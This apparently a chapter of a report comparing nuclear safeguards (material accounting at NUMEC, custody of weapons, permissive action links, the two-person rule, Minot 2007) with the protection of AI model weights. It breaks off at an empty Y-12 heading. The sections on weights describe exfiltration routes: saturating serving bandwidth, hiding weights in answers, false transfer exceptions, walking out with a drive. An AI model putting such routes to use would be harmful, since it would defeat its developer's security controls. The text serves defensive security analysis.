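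State ownership has not always produced good security. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12, a government complex in Tennessee, and reached the outer wall of the building that stores much of the country's highly enriched uranium. They spray-painted slogans on it before a guard arrested them. The government owned the site and the uranium, and contractors ran and guarded the plant.

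This arrangement would suit frontier models better than a complete takeover. The government could own the weights and the data center while the engineers who know how to run the model stayed with their present employer, although the insiders would then be the same people.

### How accountants look for missing material

Guards can miss a theft, especially if an employee takes a little at a time. Nuclear plants therefore also compare their records with what is physically there. Staff stop or slow the process, clean out the equipment, weigh every container and take samples to measure how much uranium or plutonium is inside. They then calculate:

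inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the period with 100 kilograms, receives 20 and ships 15, counting recorded waste as a shipment. Its books should show 105 kilograms. If staff measure only 104.2, the unexplained 0.8 kilograms is the inventory difference.

The significance of a 0.8 kilogram gap depends on how precise the measurements are. Suppose each of the four quantities has a typical error of 0.5 percent, or about 0.5 kilograms for each of the two stocks, 0.1 for the receipts and 0.08 for the shipments. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 0.73 kilograms, so a gap of 0.8 is unremarkable. If the errors were only 0.1 percent, the combined error would be about 0.15 kilograms. A gap more than five times that size would be very unlikely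 to arise by chance, and the plant would have to investigate.

Inspectors also consider how much material a bomb needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects civilian nuclear plants, defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. A gap of 0.8 kilograms is therefore a tenth of a significant quantity for plutonium, but only about 3 percent for uranium. A thief who took 0.8 kilograms of plutonium every month would have a significant quantity in ten months. Accountants therefore also watch the running total, because random errors tend to cancel over time while steady theft adds up.

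The method works worst at large plants. An error of 0.5 percent on a stock of five tonnes is 25 kilograms, so enough uranium for a bomb could go missing without standing out from the error. The gap is also harder to judge when the process is new. In one case the Atomic Energy Commission accepted a gap of about 6 kilograms out of about 750 kilograms of plutonium, because nobody had made that type of reactor fuel before.

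### The uranium missing from Apollo

The best-known failure of this system happened at the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. The chemist Zalman Shapiro founded the company in 1957 to process uranium into reactor fuel. The government owned nearly all the uranium NUMEC handled.

In 1955 the commission had decided not to impose detailed accounting or security rules on licensees. It reasoned that "prudent businessmen" would look after expensive material if they had to pay for losses, and that heavy criminal penalties would deter theft. The General Accounting Office traced the trouble at Apollo directly to this policy.

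Inspectors found problems at NUMEC for years. In 1962 a team from the commission's headquarters reported incomplete ledgers and losses that staff couldn't trace to any part of the plant. The company had taken no physical inventory between March 1961 and May 1962. The commission's New York office objected that the team was holding a private company to the standards of a government plant. In 1964 inspectors found mislabeled containers and, under some contracts, more uranium than the company was supposed to have.

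That September inspectors counted the uranium for a nuclear rocket engine that Westinghouse was developing for the government. The books showed 274,248 grams and the inspectors found 185,809, a gap of 88,439 grams, or almost a third of the total. But NUMEC was still processing uranium during the count, and after some delays the commission canceled the rest of the survey. Another inventory in spring 1965 found a loss of 53 kilograms of uranium-235 on the contract.

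NUMEC argued that some of the uranium was in about 700 used air filters. It also dug up two buried waste pits and recovered about 7.4 kilograms. In November 1965 the commission sent a larger team, which put the plant's total losses since 1957 at 178 kilograms of uranium-235. The team could trace 84.2 kilograms to known causes such as waste and discharges, but could not explain the other 93.8 kilograms, nearly four significant quantities. The New Zealand Press Association's *Enough For Six Bombs*, a newspaper report from September 1966, reported a loss of roughly that size.

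By the end of 1966 NUMEC's records showed receipts of 21,750 kilograms of uranium-235, shipments of 19,865 and a remaining stock of 1,625. The difference of 260 kilograms, or 1.2 percent of receipts, includes losses that the company could explain. Losses kept growing under the plant's later owner. Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair* reports a final figure of 337 kilograms after the plant closed, most of it from NUMEC's years.

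Many investigators have suspected that some of the uranium went to Israel's nuclear weapons program. Mattson, a former Nuclear Regulatory Commission official, sets out the evidence. Glenn Seaborg, who had chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded in 1978 that the CIA had found highly enriched uranium of American origin near the Israeli nuclear complex at Dimona. Shapiro had dealings with Israeli officials, including intelligence officers. In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that one night in 1965 he had seen armed strangers at Apollo load canisters onto a truck, with papers that gave Israel as the destination.

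There are reasons to doubt that Israel took the material. The employee spoke fifteen years later, after the plant's owner had fired him, and the CIA has not released the records behind its claim. The work on the rocket fuel was new and, in NUMEC's words, "extremely dirty and dusty", so large losses were plausible. The government never charged Shapiro. In *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?*, Gilinsky and Mattson (2014) are persuaded that Israel took the material, though Mattson elsewhere calls the evidence strong but not incontrovertible. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*, government auditors concluded in 1978 that the investigations had produced "no definitive answer".

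Accounting could reveal that uranium was missing, but only years later and without showing where it had gone. It could also miss a theft. In February 1966 the commission's staff told the commissioners that their system rested on a "presumption of honesty". The staff said that a company conspiring with a foreign government could in theory have shipped out even more uranium than its records showed as lost.

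Federal ownership didn't prevent the loss either, since the government owned the uranium the whole time. Charging the company for missing uranium was a weak incentive because the price reflected its value as fuel. NUMEC's bill for the 53 kilograms was about $735,000, or about $14 a gram, so a significant quantity cost about $350,000. A government that wanted a bomb would have paid far more. The incentive is weak for AI companies too, because a company whose weights are stolen loses sales but doesn't bear most of the harm that a thief could do with the weights.

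The commission changed its policy in 1966. By January 1967 it had approved rules requiring certain licensees to submit written accounting procedures and count their material at least once a year. The General Accounting Office thought the commission should have put a resident inspector in the plant.

### The government's own books

Plants under direct government control had large gaps in their accounts too. The Energy Department's national plutonium accounts showed 2.8 tonnes of inventory differences as of 1994, equal to 2.5 percent of all the plutonium the United States had produced. That is about 350 significant quantities, each roughly enough for a bomb, but it doesn't mean that anyone stole the material. The figure covers five decades, and early estimates of production were rough. Plutonium also gets stuck in pipes and ducts, and some goes out with the waste.

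As a share of the material, though, the government's plutonium gap was about four times NUMEC's unexplained loss in 1965, which was about 0.6 percent of its receipts. The two are not strictly comparable, because NUMEC weighed uranium that arrived in containers, while the government had to estimate how much plutonium its reactors were making. But they give no reason to think that state ownership in itself leads to better accounting.

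The government's records also contain errors. In *Highly Enriched Uranium*, a draft report on the national stock, the Energy Department corrected the total inventory difference for K-25, an old enrichment site in Tennessee, from −43 to +113 kilograms of uranium-235. The earlier figure covered only 1987. A negative difference means a plant has more material than its books show, which is one reason accountants treat any single figure with caution.

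Publishing the figures makes gaps harder to ignore. Since taking over from the Atomic Energy Commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has released private plants' inventory differences after reviewing them and finishing any investigation (*Licensed Fuel Facility Status Report*, 1984).

### Why the method fails for weights

Suppose a company keeps one copy of its weights on a secure server, and a thief copies the file. The company started with one copy, received none, shipped none and still has one. Its inventory difference is 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0, so the accounts don't show the theft.

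Counting copies still has some use. A company that lists every authorized copy can search its own servers for others, such as a test copy that an engineer forgot to delete. It can also record who opens the file. But neither step will find a copy on a thief's computer. To catch a theft, the company has to watch something that a theft changes. The two best candidates are the chips a thief needs to run the model and the data leaving the building.

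### Counting AI chips

AI chips are physical and expensive, and each has a serial number. A regulator could require owners to report every chip they buy, sell or scrap, and check a sample in person. This would be easier than nuclear accounting because chips can be counted individually, while some uranium collects as dust in filters, where it is hard to measure.

But running a stolen model takes few chips. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two standard servers with eight chips each can hold and run a model of one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes). Large data centers have 100,000 chips or more. If the owner of a data center that size lost track of one chip in a thousand, the missing 100 could run six copies of the model. A thief could also rent chips from a cloud company, in which case the chip accounts would show nothing unusual.

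Chip accounting is better suited to finding large operations. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and so does serving one to millions of users. A register could show who has that much computing power, which would help a government find an unlicensed developer or stop a rival from building up capacity. It would do little against a spy agency that wants one copy for its own hackers. The register would also cover only one country, while the thieves that governments worry about most are abroad. Export controls can reduce the supply of chips there, but inspectors can't count the chips.

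### Limiting outgoing data

Model weights are large, so sending them out takes time, and a company can make it take longer by limiting the connection speed. Sending one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, an ordinary speed for a home connection, and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

A thief who needs 93 days has to hide the extra traffic from the company for three months. The stolen model also loses value in the meantime. If open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, as the UK estimate that Hedlin cites suggests, a three-month theft uses up about half of that lead. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights.

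Limiting outgoing data is difficult because a company has to send data out to do business. A token is about four bytes, so a user who receives 50 tokens a second needs 1,600 bits a second, and 100,000 simultaneous users need 160 megabits a second. A thief who took over all of that capacity could remove a terabyte of weights in about 14 hours. Limits on individual servers don't solve this. If a company has 1,000 servers and limits each to 1 megabit a second, a thief who controls all of them can still take the weights in a little over two hours.

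A company can do better by separating its traffic. Answers to users could pass through a gateway that accepts only text in the expected form and compares its volume with the number of requests. All other traffic from the building, such as maintenance data, would share a much smaller limit. A skilled thief might still hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, but only slowly. The thief could halve the transfer time by first storing each number with half as many digits, though this would make the model somewhat worse.

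Companies have legitimate reasons to make large transfers. They move weights between data centers, install them on new servers and make backups, and each of these needs an exception to the limit. An attacker who gets a false exception approved could steal the weights without staying under the limit.

The limits also don't stop someone from walking out with a disk. A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket and, unlike stolen plutonium, gives off no radiation for a detector at the gate to pick up. Guards would have to search people by hand, and the company would have to keep portable drives away from the machines that hold the weights.

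## Weapons in military hands and the locks put on them

The government has owned every finished American nuclear weapon from the start, but for twenty years the civilian Atomic Energy Commission and the armed forces disagreed over which of them should have custody. The armed forces gradually won. As they did, Congress and the White House looked for a way to keep authority over the use of weapons at distant bases, and they settled on a coded lock. Engineers could copy this control for model weights more directly than most other nuclear controls, because software can lock a file too.

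### Truman keeps the bombs in civilian hands

The 1946 act gave the commission custody of the weapons it made but let the President transfer them to the military. The U.S. Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) covers the dispute over custody from then on. The study was top secret, and the Pentagon released only portions of it, according to the National Security Archive's *Electronic Briefing Book No. 20* (1999). It is one side's account, and censors removed many of the numbers, but it includes the commission's arguments at length.

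At first there were few weapons to hold. In April 1947 David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, briefed President Truman on the stockpile. The written report left the number of bombs blank, and Lilienthal gave the figure aloud. There were about 13, none assembled, and no competent team was available to assemble them.

The military's main argument was speed. General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the committee that linked the services to the commission, wrote to Lilienthal that the forces could not always be ready to use the bombs unless they had them. Other officers added that crews would rely only on a weapon they had handled and repaired themselves. They also wanted a single chain of command, because a job with "two masters" could fail through confusion.

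Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought the weapons were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. He also wanted his scientists to keep inspecting them, since inspections led to better designs. Lilienthal objected more on principle, arguing that only the President could change the arrangement that put civilians in charge of the bombs. In June 1948 he turned down a compromise that would have given the military custody and the scientists access. He conceded only that the commission could not keep custody of bombs at overseas bases.

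Days later the Soviet blockade of Berlin led Truman to send B-29 bombers to Europe, but the bombs stayed in the United States. In July James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, asked Truman to transfer the stockpile to the military. Truman refused, although the argument from speed should have been most persuasive during a crisis. He announced that custody of atomic weapons was "the proper function of the civil authorities". His formal reply cited public policy, the link between custody and weapon research, the efficiency of the existing system and the state of the world.

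The commission's victory was smaller than it looked, because it did not have enough staff to look after its own bombs. Military technicians did most of the work under its supervision. At one storage site, code-named Baker, the commission had eleven employees and the military about 500. By 1950 people could no longer claim that soldiers were unable to maintain the weapons, and in 1951 at least one commissioner considered his agency's custody "an empty concept".

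### How the armed forces got the weapons

Early bombs came in two parts. The nuclear capsule, which held the plutonium or uranium, stayed outside the casing until shortly before use, so a President could give the military most of a bomb without giving it a working one. In 1950, as war began in Korea, Truman let the services store casings and other non-nuclear parts in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. The commission kept the capsules in the United States, ready to be flown out.

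The military received its first capsules in 1951. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, heard indirectly that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked Truman for a small number of complete weapons. By the time Dean reached the White House on April 6, Truman had already decided to approve the request, and in late June the Air Force took the weapons to Guam. Two years later Eisenhower allowed the military to match its casings with capsules wherever the United States could make the decision alone. Both decisions favored speed, since a bomb without its capsule could not be used until one was flown from America.

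In August 1955 Eisenhower gave the armed forces more of the smaller weapons but left anything above 600 kilotons, about forty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, in the custody of the Atomic Energy Commission, even on military bases and ships. Civilian custodians had to accompany these larger weapons, and nobody could put a nuclear capsule into one unless the custodian approved and was present.

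Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, complained about this in April 1956. If a base had to evacuate its aircraft in an emergency, a bomber might take off with an incomplete weapon and have to land before it could attack. A civilian's presence aboard a warship might also reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying. The commission responded by appointing ships' captains, and later base commanders, as its own custodians. It formally still held the bombs, but it now relied on these officers to control their own access to them.

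In 1959 Eisenhower transferred the large weapons on military bases and ships as well. The armed forces then held about 82 percent of a stockpile that had grown to 12,305 weapons. Two years later the commission briefly held up Eisenhower's last transfer order because it feared that civilian control was eroding. Roswell Gilpatrick, the deputy secretary of defense, told President Kennedy he disagreed that moving weapons to the Defense Department eroded civilian control. Kennedy let the transfers for American forces go ahead.

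By 1966 the commission still had custody of about 1,800 weapons, roughly 6 percent of the total, at storage sites that the military ran. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed handing them over to the military, which would cut 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967, and the commission and the Defense Department signed the agreement in March.

After 1948, decisions about nuclear custody almost always favored speed over civilian control, largely because the weapons changed. Missiles in silos and submarines carried their warheads all the time, and decisions had to be made in minutes rather than hours. It was no longer practical for a civilian to keep the nuclear capsule in a separate room.

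The President kept the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, though in 1956 Eisenhower gave commanders advance approval to use them in the air defense of the United States. By then the President's control depended on commanders obeying orders, because the transfers had given them complete weapons. When the commission held the capsules, a commander who wanted to act alone lacked a piece of the bomb.

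### American bombs on allied aircraft

The problem was worse in Europe, where some of the people standing next to American weapons did not answer to the President. In December 1957 the United States offered to station warheads with its NATO allies "under U.S. custody" and to release them if war came. But the Atomic Energy Act barred any foreign government from possessing an American atomic weapon. The act used the word "possession" and never mentioned "custody". NATO's military headquarters defined custody as enough control that it would take "an act of force" to get at a weapon without permission, but did not specify how much force.

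When a weapon would be used only after several hours' warning, American soldiers held back a part it needed to detonate, either the capsule or an arming plug. But NATO also wanted some aircraft ready to take off within fifteen minutes. By early 1960 its supreme commander, an American general, had authorized this alert for two aircraft in each squadron of the allies he considered capable. These aircraft could have bombs aboard while they waited, but an American custodian controlled the bombs until release. Some missiles could be launched only if an American and an allied officer each turned a key.

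Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional body that oversaw the commission, thought this broke the law. Senator Clinton Anderson believed the United States lost sole custody as soon as a bomb was attached to an allied plane. Representative Chet Holifield could accept a sentry guarding a parked plane, which he compared to a soldier guarding a storage bunker, but not a plane in the air. The State and Defense Departments maintained that the United States kept custody in both cases.

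Holifield led a tour of the European bases late in 1960. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist on the tour, later recalled finding a lone young American sentry with a rifle guarding allied aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs. In a report that reached the new administration early in 1961, the subcommittee accused the Defense Department of ignoring the intent of the act and of not telling Congress about the alert until after it had begun. The subcommittee urged the government to change either the law, openly, or the procedures, and called for a permissive action link on every weapon in NATO Europe.

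Agnew took the problem to Donald Cotter, an engineer at Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. Sandia developed the lock, a coded switch for use inside a weapon. The idea was new enough that a letter from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy called it both "Prescribed Action Link" and "permissive link".

Kennedy was already worried about the same weapons. In April 1961 he issued a directive on securing them against unauthorized use, listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* of his national security memoranda. In April 1962 he ordered locks for the weapons that supported allied forces. On June 6, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), National Security Action Memorandum 160, extended the order to weapons for American forces in NATO.

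### What Kennedy's advisers wanted the lock to do

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had sent him a review of the options a week earlier. It distinguished four possible aims, each technically harder than the one before:

- to stop a single mentally ill person from using a weapon, which existing precautions already did in part;
- to meet the legal and political requirements for American control, a question Wiesner left to others;
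- to prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis or in battle;
- to make a weapon useless to an organized group or a foreign power that seized it, which Wiesner thought would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop a disturbed individual and would deter unauthorized use by troops. He did not promise that it would defeat a capable thief with time to work on the weapon.

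He priced five versions of the program. The smallest covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the allied aircraft on alert, for $2.9 million. The largest covered every American weapon for NATO, including those in Britain and on carriers in European waters, for $23.4 million, with installation complete by August 1964. Kennedy chose the largest. Congress had worried mainly about allies, but this version also put locks on weapons held by American troops.

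In March 1963 the U.S. National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority. That November Kennedy (1963) approved procedures for writing weapon safety rules and asked for a summary of how the new permissive action links would operate. The work was still unfinished in June 1965, ten months after the planned completion date, when a new directive called for locks on the weapons in continental Europe "at the earliest practicable date".

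### How a permissive action link works

A permissive action link sits between the order to arm a weapon and the parts that carry it out. The first type was an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon inoperable until it received a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take that lock, so as a stopgap technicians fitted a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Wiesner wanted future weapons to have an electronic lock built into their circuitry. The more closely the lock is built into the arming system, the less a thief gains by simply removing it.

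Later versions also limit the number of wrong codes. A six-digit code has 1,000,000 possible values, from 000000 to 999999. Someone who guesses at random, without repeating a guess, and has ten tries before the weapon locks him out will succeed with a probability of

10 / 1,000,000 = 1 / 100,000

With a four-digit code, the same ten tries would succeed one time in 1,000. Without a limit on tries, either code would protect the weapon only until someone guessed it. A short code is therefore safe only because the lock limits the number of guesses and the guesser cannot disable that limit.

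The code also separates authority to use a weapon from custody of it. A sergeant in Germany can guard, move and maintain a bomb without being able to arm it, as long as someone else has the code. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the code, from a distant headquarters, which would send it with the order to fire, to the American custodian beside the weapon. Giving it to the custodian would leave the weapon exactly as ready and as tightly controlled as before.

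### Always and never

Nuclear engineers call their standard for a weapon "always/never". It must always work when the President orders its use, and it must never detonate otherwise, whether through an accident, a theft or an unauthorized order. These requirements conflict, because adding a lock reduces the risk of an unwanted detonation but also makes the weapon less likely to work when ordered. A code can get lost, a radio link can fail, and the people who know the code can die in the first attack.

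Officers responsible for fighting a war tend to worry more about "always", the requirement that weapons work whenever their use is ordered. When the Kennedy administration ordered the locks, some people asked whether rushed equipment would make the weapons less reliable. Wiesner thought the mechanism was too simple to do much harm. He called getting the unlocking number to the right people "a communication and management problem", and this has turned out to be harder than the mechanism itself.

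The best-known dispute concerns the Minuteman, the missile that the Air Force has kept in underground silos since the early 1960s. In August 1963, officials put off a decision on locks for the missile until they had a feasibility report, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). The launch system did later get locks, but in 2004 Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote that Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force in charge of the missiles, had set the code to eight zeros so that the locks could not delay a launch. He remembered a checklist that told crews to make sure nobody had dialed in any other digit. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who had pushed for the locks, told Blair that he had never heard of this and was outraged.

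The Air Force later told Congress that no one had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. That contradicts Blair's account, but his memory of the checklist may still be right, since the dials could have been set to zero for some other reason. No public document settles the matter. Blair's account is at least plausible given the incentives, because the command that had to launch on time also managed the code.

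Britain decided against such locks. Until the Royal Air Force retired its last nuclear bombs in 1998, its crews armed them with an ordinary key instead of a code from higher up. The crew of a British Trident submarine can still launch its missiles without a code from shore. The Royal Navy objected in the 1960s that a lock would imply its officers might disobey orders. A better argument for Britain's choice is that a small country could lose its whole leadership in one attack, and a submarine waiting for a code would then deter nobody. The United States Navy also did without coded locks on its submarine missiles for decades.

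A state can own and hold its weapons and still choose to rely on the loyalty of its crews rather than on locks. Britain has had no known unauthorized launch, but neither has any other state, and Britain has so few weapons and crews that its record is weak evidence on whether locks are necessary.

### Locking a file

Encryption is the obvious equivalent of a weapon's lock for model weights. A program uses a secret number, the key, to scramble the file into one of about the same size, which can't be read without the key. Storing files in this form is called encryption at rest. It protects the weights if someone steals a disk, which is hard to prevent by limiting outgoing data, because the thief couldn't run the encrypted file.

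A six-digit code is adequate for a bomb that limits wrong guesses, but it would not protect an encrypted file, because a thief who has copied the file can make unlimited guesses on his own machines. Encryption relies instead on the length of the key. A standard key is 256 bits long, which gives 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77. A thief who tried a trillion trillion keys every second would need more than 10^45 years to try them all.

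An encrypted file is better protected than a locked weapon in one respect. It should stay useless to a thief for as long as the owner keeps the key secret and the encryption method remains unbroken, whereas Wiesner doubted that any lock could make a seized bomb permanently useless unless the bomb destroyed itself.

The owner has to unlock an encrypted model to use it, because the chips calculate with the actual weights. On an ordinary server, the software decrypts the weights and loads them into memory. A bomb stays locked until its one use, but a commercial model has to run nearly all the time, so it stays unlocked on every machine that serves customers. Encryption at rest protects the copies that nobody is running, including backups, files in transit and discarded disks.

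Engineers have tried to narrow this gap by tying keys to particular chips. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. In rough outline, the manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key. When a server starts, the chip produces a signed statement identifying itself and the software it has loaded, a step called attestation. A separate key server checks the statement against a list of approved chips and software. If both are on the list, it sends the decryption key in a form that only that chip can open, and the weights appear in readable form only inside the sealed area.

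With this arrangement, a technician in the data center or a cloud company that rents out the machines can have custody of a server that runs the model without being able to read the weights, a position close to that of the sergeant in Germany. A company could also install a model in a government building, or abroad, and still be able to switch it off by withholding the key. A government might not accept those terms, since the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the use of its models suggests that it would want to hold the key itself.

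The arrangement mostly shifts whom the owner has to trust. Whoever controls the list of approved software can decide what may access the weights, and the owner has to rely on the chipmaker to have built the sealed area properly. The arrangement also has its own version of the always/never problem, because if the key server goes down, no machine can restart the model and the company loses money every minute. Engineers who have to keep a service running will want spare keys and standing exceptions, for much the same reason that a missile command might want a code that everyone knows.

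### Requiring several signatures

A company can also keep any one person from holding the whole key. Mathematicians have known since the 1970s how to split a key into shares so that, for example, any two of three shares rebuild it and one alone reveals nothing. If the company, a government agency and an independent body each held a share, none of them could unlock the weights alone. The missiles in Europe that needed both an American and an allied key worked on the same principle.

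The number of shares required determines the balance between always and never. Suppose that each of three holders has a 1 percent chance of being unreachable when a proper request arrives, and a 1 percent chance of approving an improper one. If their failures are independent, the results are:

| Approvals required | A proper request fails | An improper request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One holder, acting alone | 1% | 1% |
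| Any one of three | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 3% | 0.0001% |

A two-of-three arrangement is attractive because it is better than a single holder on both counts. The figures are optimistic, though, because failures are often not independent. One cyberattack or war could affect all three holders at once.

Some proposals apply the idea to AI chips, which would stop running without permission. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described one version in January 2025. Every industrial-scale AI chip would contain a small trusted module that let the chip keep running only if it received new signatures each week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the signers could not stop one country's chips and leave another's running.

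Weekly permission makes the "always" requirement much harder to meet than it is for a bomb, which a President may never ask to use. If all three bodies have to sign and each is unreachable 1 percent of the time, the chance of a stoppage is 3 percent in any one week and about 79 percent over a year. Requiring only two of the three signatures reduces the yearly figure to about 1.5 percent, but it also lets two bodies keep the chips running over the third's objection.

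Buterin's proposal was meant as a brake on AI development as a whole, not as protection for weights. A thief could run a stolen model on such chips for as long as everyone else could run theirs. To stop him, the chips would have to check who is running which model. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, supports controls of this general kind, including attestation in the chip and limits on computing jobs that lack it. He proposes them as an alternative to restricting access to open models, and acknowledges difficulties with older chips, the number of chips to verify, and civil liberties.

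Older chips may be the most serious of these gaps. A lock built into new chips would not affect those that data centers already own or those that a country makes for itself. Smuggling is a smaller problem, but Gomes cites an American prosecution of a network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. A smuggled chip with a built-in lock would at least still have it when it reached the buyer.

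### After a theft

A permissive action link is a lock built into the weapon, so a thief has to defeat it on that particular bomb while soldiers are looking for him. If he succeeds, he has one weapon and has learned little that makes the next one easier to steal.

Most of the locks on a model are outside the weights. The sealed chip, the key server and the holders of the key shares are all part of the owner's system, so they do not protect a decrypted copy once it is stolen. The thief can run that copy on ordinary chips and give it to others, who can use it without breaking any locks.

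A company can't undo the leak of a decryption key afterwards either. Custodians who suspect that someone has learned a weapon's code can replace it, which makes the old code useless. The company can re-encrypt its files with a new key, but a thief who has already copied the old files can still open them with the old key.

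## The two-person rule and the screening of people

Coded locks keep a weapon from working without permission, but people still have to move it, guard it and replace its worn parts. A technician working on an open weapon could damage it or try to get around the lock. The American military therefore never leaves one person alone with a weapon, and it screens everyone who comes near one. AI developers have copied some of these precautions to protect their model weights.

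### What the second person must be able to see

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) applies the two-person rule to any operation with a nuclear weapon and to certain components that each service chooses. Both people must be able to detect "incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task, so a guard who can't tell whether a technician is replacing a part or sabotaging it doesn't count as the second person.

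The U.S. Air Force also requires both people to have passed its reliability screening, completed safety training and been formally assigned to the task. It calls the places where the rule applies "no-lone zones". A violation occurs as soon as a lone person in such a zone has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if he touches nothing. This makes the rule easier to enforce, because nobody has to prove what he intended. The Air Force allows an exception in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the weapon. War exercises do not count as emergencies, according to a line quoted in The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*.

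Some people cannot serve on these teams, however trustworthy they are. An earlier Department of Defense directive excluded anyone with access to "Sigma 14" information, the Energy Department's category for information on how to defeat a weapon's protections against unauthorized use.

The Department doesn't claim these measures give "absolute assurance", and it layers them so that one failure is not enough to cause a disaster. The Department of Defense (2024) has since widened one of its basic standards to cover unauthorized actions "by physical or digital means".

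### The Personnel Reliability Program

A second person is useful only if he is honest and alert. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sets out how commanders select people for nuclear duty. An official reads the candidate's background investigation and personnel file, medical staff review his health records, and he takes a drug test. The official then interviews him in person. Candidates must show sound judgment, emotional stability and "allegiance to the United States". They also need a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty, a criterion that ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025) still lists.

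The amount of screening depends on the job. Bomber pilots, missile crews and technicians who understand the weapon hold "critical" positions and need eligibility for a Top Secret clearance. Crane operators and most guards, who have access but little technical knowledge, hold "controlled" positions and need eligibility only for Secret. Clerks and cooks in the same unit are outside the program. A commander can provisionally certify someone whose investigation is unfinished, but two people with provisional status may not form a team.

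The program also keeps checking people after they join. They must report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's. An officer quoted in Whiteman Air Force Base's *AF improves its personnel reliability program* gave the example of a pending divorce, which someone in an ordinary job might keep private. Commanders can look at police records and credit reports. They can suspend a person for up to a year or "decertify" him (remove him from nuclear duty), subject to review by a more senior official.

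In 2012 the program covered more than 12,000 Air Force personnel and took nearly 38,000 hours of work at the bases, or about three hours per person. The Department of Energy, which runs a parallel program for staff at its weapon plants and laboratories, estimated that about 9,100 people would complete its forms that year. Figures on removals are older. Herbert Abrams, a Stanford physician who studied human error in the nuclear forces, compiled Pentagon data showing that in the late 1970s the services removed about 5,000 people a year from a program of nearly 120,000, or roughly 4 percent. Commanders did use their power to remove people, but nobody can count the unreliable people they missed.

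### Minot, August 2007

The best-known failure of these controls was a mistake rather than a theft. On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber was due to carry twelve cruise missiles without warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. The missiles hang from racks called pylons, with one pylon of six missiles under each wing. The *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) by the Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, traces the error to a late change in the plan. Maintenance staff replaced one of the scheduled pylons with another whose missiles had parts close to expiry. They didn't change the documents that crews used each day, so the crews fetched the original pylon, which still had six nuclear warheads.

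Four groups should have noticed the mistake, but none of them followed the procedure properly. The crew that opened the storage building was supposed to check every missile in it first. The crew that towed the missiles, the ground chief who accepted them and the bomber's own crew then each had to check the payload. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, the officer responsible for the last check looked at only one pylon, the one with the harmless missiles.

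The bomber flew to Barksdale and sat on the ramp for nine hours before a crew there followed the procedure and found the warheads, each with roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing published as *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), Senator Carl Levin said that nobody had missed them for more than 36 hours.

The people at Minot worked in crews, so a second person was generally there, but that person did not help because both believed the missiles were empty. If four groups each miss an error one time in a hundred, and their mistakes are independent, all four will miss it one time in 100 million. At Minot the mistakes were not independent, because each group could assume that the one before it had checked.

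Earlier shortcuts made this worse. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, but crews had got used to hitching up the trailer before it was finished. The Air Force no longer required each crew to verify serial numbers and sign when it took custody of bomber weapons, though it still did for missile warheads. Minot stored live and inert missiles in the same building. Crews had once marked the inert ones with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 they used a sheet of paper. Some airmen didn't think "verify" meant going to look. Inspectors missed all of this, and some of their exercises involved as few as one aircraft.

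The Air Force removed seven leaders from their posts and temporarily decertified 90 people. It blamed poor leadership and discipline among a small group of airmen, while the Defense Science Board blamed more than a decade of declining attention to nuclear work. The board's explanation is more convincing because the board found the same confusion when it talked to other crews. Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board* that a follow-up review three and a half years after the incident found progress but also serious remaining issues. The review's recommendations included inspecting the units less often.

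### Y-12, July 2012

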